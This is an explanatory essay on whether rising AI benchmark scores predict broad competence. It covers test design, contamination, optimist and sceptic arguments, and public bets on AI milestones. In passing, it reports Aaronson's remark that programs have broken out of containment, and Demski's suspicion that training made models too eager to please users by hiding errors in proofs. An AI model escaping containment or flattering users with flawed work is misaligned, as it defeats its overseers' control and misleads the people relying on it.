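# Does progress on AI benchmarks predict broad competence?

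## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or, with additional software, operate a computer. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, and the scores have risen quickly. Many people conclude that the models are becoming broadly capable, but others disagree about whether the scores support that conclusion.

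General capability and broad competence are easy to confuse. General capability is an ability, if one exists, that raises a model's performance on many different kinds of tasks. Broad competence means doing well across the range of work people do, including work that no benchmark covers. A model might become broadly competent through a general capability. It might also do so without one, if its developers train it on so many separate jobs that it does most of them well.

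### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer.

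*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test of the same question-and-answer kind. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects and came from nearly a thousand experts. In one, the model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone embedded in the tendon sheet of a hummingbird's tail muscle. The correct answer is 6, according to *Superminds Test* (2026), a study that reused the questions. Phan and colleagues used a second model to compare each reply with the stored answer, so that a decimal and the equivalent fraction would be treated the same. The score is the percentage of correct replies.

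Phan and colleagues also tried every candidate question on several leading models and threw out those the models could answer. Some 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models couldn't answer, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these. The low initial scores, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, were therefore partly by design. They noted how quickly models had mastered earlier benchmarks, and thought it plausible that models could pass 50% on this one by the end of 2025.

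An agent test requires a model to carry out a task rather than answer a question. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 such tasks, set on a working desktop computer. One is to delete Amazon's cookies from the web browser. A configuration file starts a simulated computer and sets its initial state. The model receives a screenshot, replies with an action such as a click at a certain point, and gets a new screenshot. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script then fetches the browser's cookie data, and the score depends only on whether Amazon's cookies are gone, not on how the model removed them.

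A benchmark score measures a model together with its test setup, which includes the software, tools and instructions that testers use with it. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 5.0% of the tasks when given only screenshots and 11.2% when also given a text listing of what was on the screen.

The hummingbird question and the cookie task are both well-specified problems, meaning the task is stated in full in advance and somebody can check the answer. In open-ended work, the goal, the context or the standard of success is partly unstated, and the worker has to work it out along the way. Most benchmarks use problems that are well specified or close to it, because software has to grade the answers. Phan and colleagues prohibited open-ended questions. Fewer than one in ten of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

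A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was saturated by the time Phan and colleagues wrote, with leading models scoring above 90%. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took about two years from the end of 2023 to become saturated. A saturated benchmark still shows that models can do the tasks in it.

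Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer from memory. Contamination happens easily. For example, the hummingbird question and its answer now appear together in the appendix of a public paper, which could end up in any later model's training data. Phan and colleagues kept a set of questions private to detect models that succeeded by fitting the public ones.

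Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A benchmark can lack it even if none of the test questions leaked into the training data. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam whose setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because calculators are forbidden. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers, even though most people would consider both to be mathematics.

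### Three claims that people run together

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) observes that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. For example, the paper that introduced MMLU described it as a measure of the knowledge a model acquires in training, but by 2024 the paper introducing a successor test described MMLU as a measure of general intelligence. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points out that MMLU's creators had never made that claim.

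Someone who moves from scores to competence usually relies on three claims at once:

1. Models that score higher on one benchmark score higher on others.
2. As scores rise over the years, ability rises with them.
3. Scores predict performance on open-ended work that nobody has tested.

Each of these inferences needs its own evidence. To find out whether scores on different benchmarks go together, researchers compare many models on many benchmarks at one point in time. This comparison doesn't show what a rise in scores over time means. If each generation of models has seen more of the old questions than the last, scores can climb on every benchmark while ability stays the same. Some researchers track a more tangible quantity, such as the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model completes it with a 50% success rate. Whether scores predict performance on untested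 work is hard to check directly, because checking requires testing the work. The closest substitute is to see whether scores on an old test predict results on a new, more realistic one.

A small example shows how scores can go together and still predict badly. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1, every step up on one test goes with a proportional step up on the other; at 0 there is no such tendency. Take four invented models, their scores on two benchmarks, and the share of real jobs that each would finish at two firms:

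| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Jobs finished at firm P | Jobs finished at firm Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 6% | 8% |
| B | 55% | 45% | 9% | 12% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| D | 85% | 75% | 8% | 20% |

The two benchmarks correlate perfectly with each other. At firm P, however, the correlation between benchmark X and finished jobs is only about 0.14, and a manager who picked model D for its scores would have done slightly better with B. At firm Q, the benchmarks rank the models correctly and the correlation is 1, yet model D scores 85% on the benchmark and finishes one job in five. This is possible because correlation doesn't depend on the level of the results, and would be the same if every model's result were sixty points lower.

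*OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators published in June 2026, comes close to firm Q's experience. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. In one task, the model has to submit an expense claim. It must read the reimbursement guide, use an outdated web portal, match receipts against email and bank records, and find an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. The scoring compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average.

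Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older test. It completed 20.6% of the new tasks, or 54.8% with credit for partial progress. It was still the best of the models tested, so a buyer who chose it for its old score would have made a good choice but greatly overestimated how much work it would finish. The designers looked for difficulties that earlier tests had neglected, so the drop does not measure how models do on an average office task, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the old score was a poor guide to how the same model would do on longer work of a similar kind.

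On an Epoch AI podcast, Burnham advises against generalising far beyond a benchmark's tasks. By that standard, a high GPQA score justifies expecting a model to solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems, but GPQA was not built to measure how much this helps a working scientist. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski broadly agrees, but says that it is very hard to tell which tasks count as similar and that in practice people want to generalise further. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their own exam would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously.

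### Why the inference works better for people

In people, it is reasonable to infer wider ability from test scores, because those with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills and memories. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarize this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that could account for many correlations. The largest dimension, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores between people across many tests. Narrower abilities and chance account for the rest.

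Even among people, a correlation of 0.5 between two tests means that one accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other (the square of 0.5). The general factor summarizes such correlations, but psychologists don't understand their causes well. Still, an employer who knows only that a candidate reads exceptionally well has some grounds to expect decent arithmetic. Researchers have also checked human test scores against school grades and job performance, though they still argue about the results.

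None of this transfers to machines automatically. Sühr and colleagues compare the attempt to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm: the device may show a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot had died. Their reason lies in how psychologists make tests. They write items for a particular population, try them on a sample of it, and use the answers to estimate how strongly each item reflects the trait they are after. In the simplest version, the score on item *i* is

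*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

where *ξ* is the underlying trait, *λ*ᵢ is the strength of the item's link to it, *α*ᵢ is a constant and *ε*ᵢ is noise. To compare a new group with the old one, researchers need what they call measurement invariance: test-takers with the same *ξ* must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The link that holds for English-speaking adults may be weaker for a language model, or the trait may not exist there in the same form. Data from people cannot settle this. Somebody has to study the answers that models give.

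Preparation also differs between people and machines. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines, because the training data include many similar tests and the material behind them, and memorising that would be enough for a high score. This objection is strongest for published human tests and weaker for new questions that their makers have kept private.

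An exam for people can leave out most of a job because the examiner takes those skills for granted. A law exam, for example, doesn't test whether the candidate will notice a new email. Early results on OSWorld suggest that it is unsafe to make the same assumption about models. The human participants, computer science students who had not seen the tasks before, completed between 70.5% and 75% of the tasks in each of five groups. GPT-4o, given both screenshots and the text listing, completed 41.7% of the operating-system tasks but only 6.2% of the office tasks. Models have improved enormously since 2024, so these figures are out of date, but they show how much a model's performance can vary across groups of tasks that people do about equally well.

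AI models' benchmark scores correlate with one another, but Kearns argues that the factor they share can largely reflect model size, which has no counterpart in human testing. Burnham considers it an open question whether a model's success at one task is strong evidence of success at another, as it more or less is with people. Some of the generality models have shown may come from the tasks developers included in training.

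### Three views

The optimist wager is the bet that continued benchmark progress will bring broad competence. People who make this bet are optimistic about capability, though not necessarily about safety. They expect the gaps between how well AI systems do on tested and untested work to close as scores rise.

Sceptics reply that benchmarks are mostly well-specified problems, and that contamination and practice can inflate scores even on those. They consider a rise across many benchmarks weak evidence of progress on open-ended work.

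On a third view, current models do have broad abilities, but developers produce that breadth by training one skill after another. If so, scores predict performance well on tasks similar to those covered in training and much less well on tasks unlike them.

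## The case that benchmark progress predicts broad competence

People who make the optimist wager often put it as a dare to name a problem that AI will not solve, and they seldom write out the reasoning. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, tried to do so in July 2025, in a long written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski was defending more than the wager. He began by giving even odds that AI would start to improve itself and far outstrip people before 2030, and he thought such AI would endanger human life. Broad competence is a lower bar, and most of his arguments bear on it too. Combined with those of the blogger Scott Alexander, they come to this:

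1. Models have climbed one hard test after another, often sooner than forecasters expected.
2. The climb reflects real ability. A model that performs like an undergraduate is more useful, in more subjects, than one that performs like a schoolchild.
3. Nothing about the human level makes progress likely to stop there. Learning from human writing might have set such a limit, but developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, which lets them go past it.
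4. The things models still do badly, such as acting independently for long periods, are improving too, or will improve once developers can test and train them.

Therefore, as scores keep rising, models will become competent across the range of work people do, including work that no benchmark covers.

### The record of hard tests

The first premise has the best support. Phan and colleagues meant Humanity's Last Exam to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark with broad coverage. In January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by o1. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), scored 74.2%, according to the results table on Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

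The two figures come from different test setups, because the early models answered unaided and Fable 5.2 had tools. Anthropic had tested an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, on Phan and colleagues' exam both ways. It scored 56.8% unaided and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Tools therefore added about eight points to its score, a small part of the rise from 8%. Anthropic also blocked web pages known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on one. These measures deal with cheating during the test, but not with any questions already in the training data.

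Scores started low partly by design, and Phan and colleagues warned that small gains near zero mean little. The rise to 74% is far too large for that warning to apply. Phan and colleagues had also said in advance that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced the exam in its composite index with a refined version of 1,000 questions.

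Scores on MMLU, the older set of exam questions, had also risen, and faster than informed people expected. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the best scores models would reach by June 2025. Specialists gave the actual MMLU result a 25% chance, while superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave it 7.2%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 21.4% and 9.3% respectively. Mowshowitz thinks the superforecasters relied too heavily on the rule of thumb that nothing ever happens.

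This is a good reason not to assume that scores will stop rising, but it is weaker support for the second premise, that the scores reflect something useful. Mowshowitz supports that premise with his own experience. Most of what he asked the stronger versions of GPT-5 would not have been worth asking the original GPT-4, and coding had changed even more. Many heavy users would agree, but they choose which tasks to give a model and soon learn to avoid the ones it does badly.

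### School levels and the human level

Demski starts by roughly comparing successive language models to students at rising levels of education. GPT-1 (June 2018) wrote at about an elementary-school level, GPT-2 (February 2019) at a middle-school level and GPT-3 (June 2020) at a high-school level. GPT-4 (March 2023) was like an undergraduate in every major at once, and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) was like a graduate student in all of them. If models keep improving at a similar pace, they should soon surpass the best people in every field.

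He calls this extrapolation naive. GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, but still made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic. School levels make sense for children because a child's skills grow more or less together, and GPT-4's evidently had not. The pace was also uneven, with the four steps taking 8, 16, 33 and 12 months, so the sequence is better evidence that models are improving than of when they will reach a given level.

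Still, Demski thinks the comparison is meaningful, and he used a similar chart to forecast that the models of 2027 would resemble a smart PhD student about as closely as GPT-4 resembled a smart high-schooler. He expected them not only to have memorised the research papers but also to do many of the things that make such a student interesting, because they would have picked up some of the habits of thought behind creative work.

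Demski's first reason for expecting AI to progress beyond human ability was that it would be "an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level". The range of possible ability is presumably wide, and people occupy a narrow band of it. If AI is limited by something unrelated to people, such as the supply of chips, that limit has no particular reason to fall inside the band.

Alexander makes a related argument in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In many domains, AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years. The gap between an expert and the greatest genius is smaller than the one between a child and an expert, so AI should cross it in less time. In chess and Go, AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

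Benson-Tilsen immediately objected to the coincidence argument on the grounds that language models learn mainly from data that people produced, which would explain why they might stall near the human level. Demski accepted that this "invalidates Argument 1, at least as written", referring to the ladder and its extrapolation. The objection also weakens the comparison with board games. A Go program can improve by playing, without examples from stronger players, because each game has a winner. There is no comparable way to determine that a model has written a better legal brief than any lawyer could. Alexander himself lists the shortage of training data near the top of the human range among the reasons why progress might slow down.

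### How checkable tasks raise the ceiling

Demski's reply is that the ceiling depends on the method of training, and that developers have already changed the method twice.

The early GPT models learned only by predicting text, most of it written by people. This limits such a model to the level at which people can produce a lot of text. With ChatGPT, in November 2022, OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and the developer uses that model to reward the language model for better answers. This raises the limit, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In practice the gain is smaller, because the second model learns their judgement imperfectly and people often rush the comparisons.

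The next change came in September 2024 with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and train it further on the chains that ended in a correct answer. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem, or even recognise good reasoning, as long as someone can check the result. Checking can be much easier than solving. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if nobody could have found those two numbers by hand. Demski therefore puts the new ceiling at "things-we-can-test", and adds that we can test performance far above the human level.

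This is a valid answer to the objection about human data, but it gets a model past the human level only on the tasks in its training, and broad competence requires more than that. Demski relies on some of the improvement spreading to other tasks, and he gives a reason to expect it. A model could improve at proving theorems for a while by memorising more proofs, but he argues that at some point it would have to invent new abstractions as it worked to understand the problem in front of it. Inventing abstractions this way would presumably help with other tasks too.

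Progress in mathematics has supported his view so far. In 2025 he complained that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer models only made the errors harder to spot. He suspected that training had made the models too eager to satisfy the user, and he thought better training could fix this. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, as well as help with long-standing open problems. But answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so his argument implies that progress should be fastest there, whether or not the gains spread to other subjects.

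Benson-Tilsen asked whether it counted as a test when Demski tried out new ideas in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, on a chatbot and saw its expertise fail. Demski said it did, because a test is anything people can make a benchmark for, and they could make one for that. The ceiling is then as high as people's ability to write tests. It may be very high for well-specified problems, but open-ended work is harder because the person writing the test would have to decide beforehand what a good result would be.

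Demski has other reasons to think that models' trouble with unfamiliar problems is temporary. In an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function could sometimes write the code for it, so they had inferred something they were never told. Benson-Tilsen reads this result differently. In the BabyLM Challenge contest, participants trained models to GPT-2's level on about as much language as a person encounters. Demski had believed that language models needed far more data than people because of a basic design flaw, and this result changed his mind. But GPT-2 is a very low bar, and Demski was guessing when he suggested that a larger effort could reach GPT-4's level on so little data.

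A listener at an earlier live debate between the two men had compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Each time a sceptic named a shortcoming, Demski proposed a fix, but there would always be shortcomings that nobody had named yet. Demski accepted the comparison. He argued that researchers don't need a complete theory of intelligence, because they can try again when they fail to improve a model. People will keep building benchmarks that expose what models can't do, and developers will keep training models to pass them.

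That reply makes the wager easier to defend, but it also changes the wager. If developers remove shortcomings one at a time, models become broadly competent because developers keep working on them, and no general capability is needed. This is very close to the third view, that developers train skills separately. It also leaves open what happens to skills that nobody builds a benchmark for. By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his estimate of the chance of runaway progress before 2030 from 50% to about 30%.

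### Smart enough, but short of other things

Alexander's version of the wager puts less weight on exams. He says AI is already, in a certain sense, "smart" enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, which take a higher IQ than most office work does. It falls short because it gets confused, takes too little initiative, has a poor grasp of its situation and makes things up.

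This account explains how a model can pass graduate exams and still be unable to do an office job. The exams measured one of the things the job requires, and models now have enough of it. The wager then depends on the job's other requirements. Alexander relies partly on time horizons, which have been growing exponentially. For qualities that are harder to measure, such as situational awareness, he says only that they subjectively seem to be improving about as fast. He gives a 25% chance that AI will reach his threshold by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so he allows that models may be smart enough long before they are good enough overall.

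A model can also become more intelligent but less wise. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought models had overcome. One disappointing release doesn't break a trend, but it shows that qualities like wisdom don't necessarily improve as scores rise. Testers have begun to measure some of these qualities. For instance, Artificial Analysis bases 5% of its index on how well a model avoids making up answers.

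### What the wager predicts that its rivals do not

Another hard exam could fall next month without embarrassing anyone. Sceptics expect models to do well on well-specified problems, and people who think that skills come one at a time expect developers to train for whatever the exam covers. The record of Humanity's Last Exam therefore can't settle the argument, impressive as it is. The three views disagree about other things:

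| Where to look | Optimist wager | Sceptics | Skills trained one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of test that developers have not prepared for | Each generation of models starts higher | Scores start low, whatever models score on older tests | Scores start low unless the test resembles earlier training |
| Open-ended work, as exam scores rise | Success rises with the scores | Success rises much more slowly | Success rises in the kinds of work developers train for |
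| Initiative and grasp of the situation | Improve about as fast as scores | Lag far behind | Improve where developers train them |
| Work with no benchmark and no training of its own | Improves as well | Changes little | Changes little |

Anthropic's results table allows a crude first check on the second row, because it reports scores on both Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the exam score rose from 65.6% to 74.2%, and the freelance score from 17.9% to 41.3%. The two rose together, as the wager predicts, and a sceptic who expected little improvement on realistic work would have been wrong. But GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on the freelance projects, at 20.8%, despite a much lower exam score of 57.2%. Someone who used the exam to choose between those two models for freelance work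 would have picked the one that did slightly worse at it.

The freelance index is also a published benchmark, so developers can prepare for it. Its rise counts against the idea that models improve only at exams, but it is consistent with both the wager and the view that developers train one skill after another. Telling those two apart requires tests and work that developers have not trained for. Such work is hard to observe because people tend to create a benchmark for a kind of work as soon as they become interested in how well AI does it.

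## The challenge to name a problem AI will not solve

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the range and flexibility of a human mind, was very far off. He then asked the panel to name "the least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident AI would not manage in the next two years.

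After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences like "The vase would not fit in the box because it was too big", where it takes common sense to tell what "it" refers to. Programs got 50 to 60% of these right at the time, and the panellist did not expect 80 or 90% within two years. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote his account, the prediction had a year left and had not been proved wrong.

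He cared more about the panellists' silence than about their answers. If they understood the field well enough to rule out AGI for decades, he argued, they should have found it easy to name much smaller things that AI would not do within two years. He concluded that they had no working model of future progress and were mostly saying what sounded sober.

This criticism has some force, because a forecast that rules nothing out can never be wrong and is therefore uninformative. But a researcher who doubts that AI will soon do everything people do may stay silent because they don't know which individual tasks will turn out to have a shortcut. The wording of the question also makes wrong answers likely, because naming the least impressive thing AI won't do requires people to choose something they are only just confident about.

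Yudkowsky knew that a program could master an impressive task through a shortcut, and he learned more from how a program won than from the win itself. People once thought that building a computer chess champion would require progress towards AGI. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he wrote, they mostly learned that a program could play superb chess with techniques that were little use for anything else. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most. It was therefore fair to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after seeing how Deep Blue worked. Yudkowsky took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods looked more general.

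### From Pinker's reply to Aaronson's complaint

By 2022 the argument had moved on to language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis kept finding simple questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Scott Alexander expected larger models to get them right. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote an essay defending Marcus and Davis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it that June, with his response, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

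Pinker separated the question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether making such models larger is a good way to build better AI. He regarded the puzzles as experiments on the first question. His other evidence included the fact that GPT-3 had needed about half a trillion words of training text, while children speak quite well after three years. In his view, Marcus and Davis therefore did not have to stake their case on a fixed list of puzzles. He argued that no single test should settle an empirical question for good, because researchers need more sensitive tests as they learn more.

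That is a good answer to the first question. But passing any number of tests would not show that the mind works like GPT-3, because a machine can match a person's results by entirely different means, just as aeroplanes and birds fly in different ways.

It works less well for the second. Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders, but added that even if they did, this would not show that they were approaching AGI, a concept he considered meaningless. He expected only "better and better gadgets", a prediction that no result could count against. But he also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. His explanation was that the program extrapolates text and has no way to represent intentions. He was right about GPT-3, but his explanation should also have applied to its successors, which people now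 use for both jobs.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence. He offered the example of a program that said whatever Einstein would have said, but thought a thousand times faster. He listed things that people would know by the end of the decade, including whether language models could reject absurd premises and produce original mathematical proofs. He noticed that Marcus and Alexander, who had placed bets about 2030, disagreed much less in their probabilities than in their rhetoric.

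An answer to the question about proofs came before 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The 166-page proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it. An OpenAI model checked the result in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. People and AI had both made crucial contributions, though who had done what was disputed.

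In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have said they would worry about AI only when programs broke out of containment and solved Millennium Problems. He thought both had now happened. He complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people say nobody ever denied that AI could do the latest thing, and that they will pay attention when it does the next one. As a test, he asked whether he would have agreed that the past few weeks' news looked like the start of an AI takeoff if someone had sent it back to him in 2006. He thought he would have.

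Aaronson's complaint is fair against anyone who named a sign in advance and later denied naming it. As an argument about AI, it assumes that people in 2006 were right about what solving a Millennium Problem would imply, and that assumption needs checking after Deep Blue. He also mentions that he still unloads his own dishwasher, the job one of Yudkowsky's panellists had picked.

### Marcus and his lists

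Marcus has answered the challenge more often than any other sceptic. Alexander described the usual result in *My Bet* (2022). A company releases a model that does amazing things. Somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. Then a larger model does them, and the critics look for new ones.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, made a sharper accusation in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. According to Todd, reasoning models were already much better at the kinds of tasks Marcus was still citing as failures, because they could double-check their work. Anyone who lists things AI can't do is open to this criticism, because a limit found by testing last year's model, or the free version of this year's, may no longer exist.

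But Marcus has made two kinds of list. Some list things that an existing model gets wrong. These have not held up well, although Pinker does not read them as forecasts. Others list predictions with dates attached, and these have changed less than the talk of shifting goalposts suggests.

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered him a bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and The Next Web (2022) printed the terms. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to watch a film and say accurately what was going on, read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text, or work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. He also predicted that it would be unable to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that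 a computer can check. Within days Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake to half a million dollars in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, but Musk didn't take the bet.

Marcus did commit himself to a list, and four of its five items reappear, nearly unchanged, in a bet he made in December 2024. He left out the cook because his opponent had paid little attention to robotics.

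Optimists who name dates have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a log of prominent predictions, had five settled entries by September. The only one that came true was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, which a Google DeepMind system achieved in 2025. The four misses included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A month later, Todd (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected it to be slower, superforecasters most of all. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to take between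 six and 18 months.

The two records conflict less than they seem to. A prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss in the log, while Todd treats it as nearly right. The log is also drawn from the most emphatic predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

### A bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who were not hardened sceptics, thought that some people in their circle were panicking about AI. An online post had put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years at over 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach at most one by a given date.

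Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the second bet to break even, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

Within months he had downloaded one of the benchmarks and begun to regret the list. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, before he had strictly lost, and Besiroglu on 23 December. In a retrospective, Barnett went through the milestones one at a time:

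| Milestone | What Barnett thought afterwards |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Each question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25% |
| A single training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | Existing growth would reach this easily if it lasted another three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
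| Over 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Incorrect programs can pass its checks |
| A gold medal at the IMO | People may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed, without breakages | Probably still a good choice |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in their lives |

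He was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about almost every item. He had trusted other people's descriptions of MATH as a set of difficult competition problems, and had not realised that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a small, outdated model. When a new model did far better, he concluded that the benchmark was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. Someone arguing with him replied that this was still a reason to expect AGI sooner, because it meant existing models had been more capable than anyone had noticed.

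A later commenter pointed out that AI had met all the exam and mathematics milestones, but not yet the ones for the dishwashing robot and the Tesla. A sceptic would expect AI to solve written, well-specified problems first, but an optimist would expect the same pattern if robots lag behind software.

This bet may be most useful for its effect on Barnett's other forecasts. Over about two years, his median date for AI that does very well in college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still put 22 years between them, partly because regulation or war could delay the second. He had always thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and losing a bet about benchmarks gave him no reason to close it completely.

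Several commenters objected that the small number of takers proved little, because a person who expects AI to upend the world by 2030 has little use for a payout then. For the same reason, the bets people do make tend to be about milestones well short of AGI.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made a more ambitious bet in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. To break even on average, Brundage therefore needed about a 91% chance of winning (if *p* is his chance, 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*) gives *p* = 10/11), while Marcus needed only about 9%.

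The two men tried to avoid several weaknesses of earlier bets. A panel of judges accepted by both will decide the bet and may consult anyone. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Ten separate specialist systems do not qualify, although some tailoring is allowed. Both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which rules out many later arguments.

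Nobody has ruled on any of the tasks yet. On 2 September 2026 Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number that AI had solved at "approximately zero". He was equally unimpressed when OpenAI presented its Astra model: *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes him saying that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten as far as he knew. He is a party to the bet, and at least one of the tasks looks much closer than that:

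| Task | Level | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Ordinary adult | Undecided; questions about the plot are easier to mark than a sense of humour |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the text | Ordinary adult | Undecided; needs only text, so probably easier than the film |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Ordinary adult | Undecided; Marcus says that models still make things up |
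| Learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Undecided; the judges would need games that models have never seen |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Expert | Undecided; a single invented case means failure |
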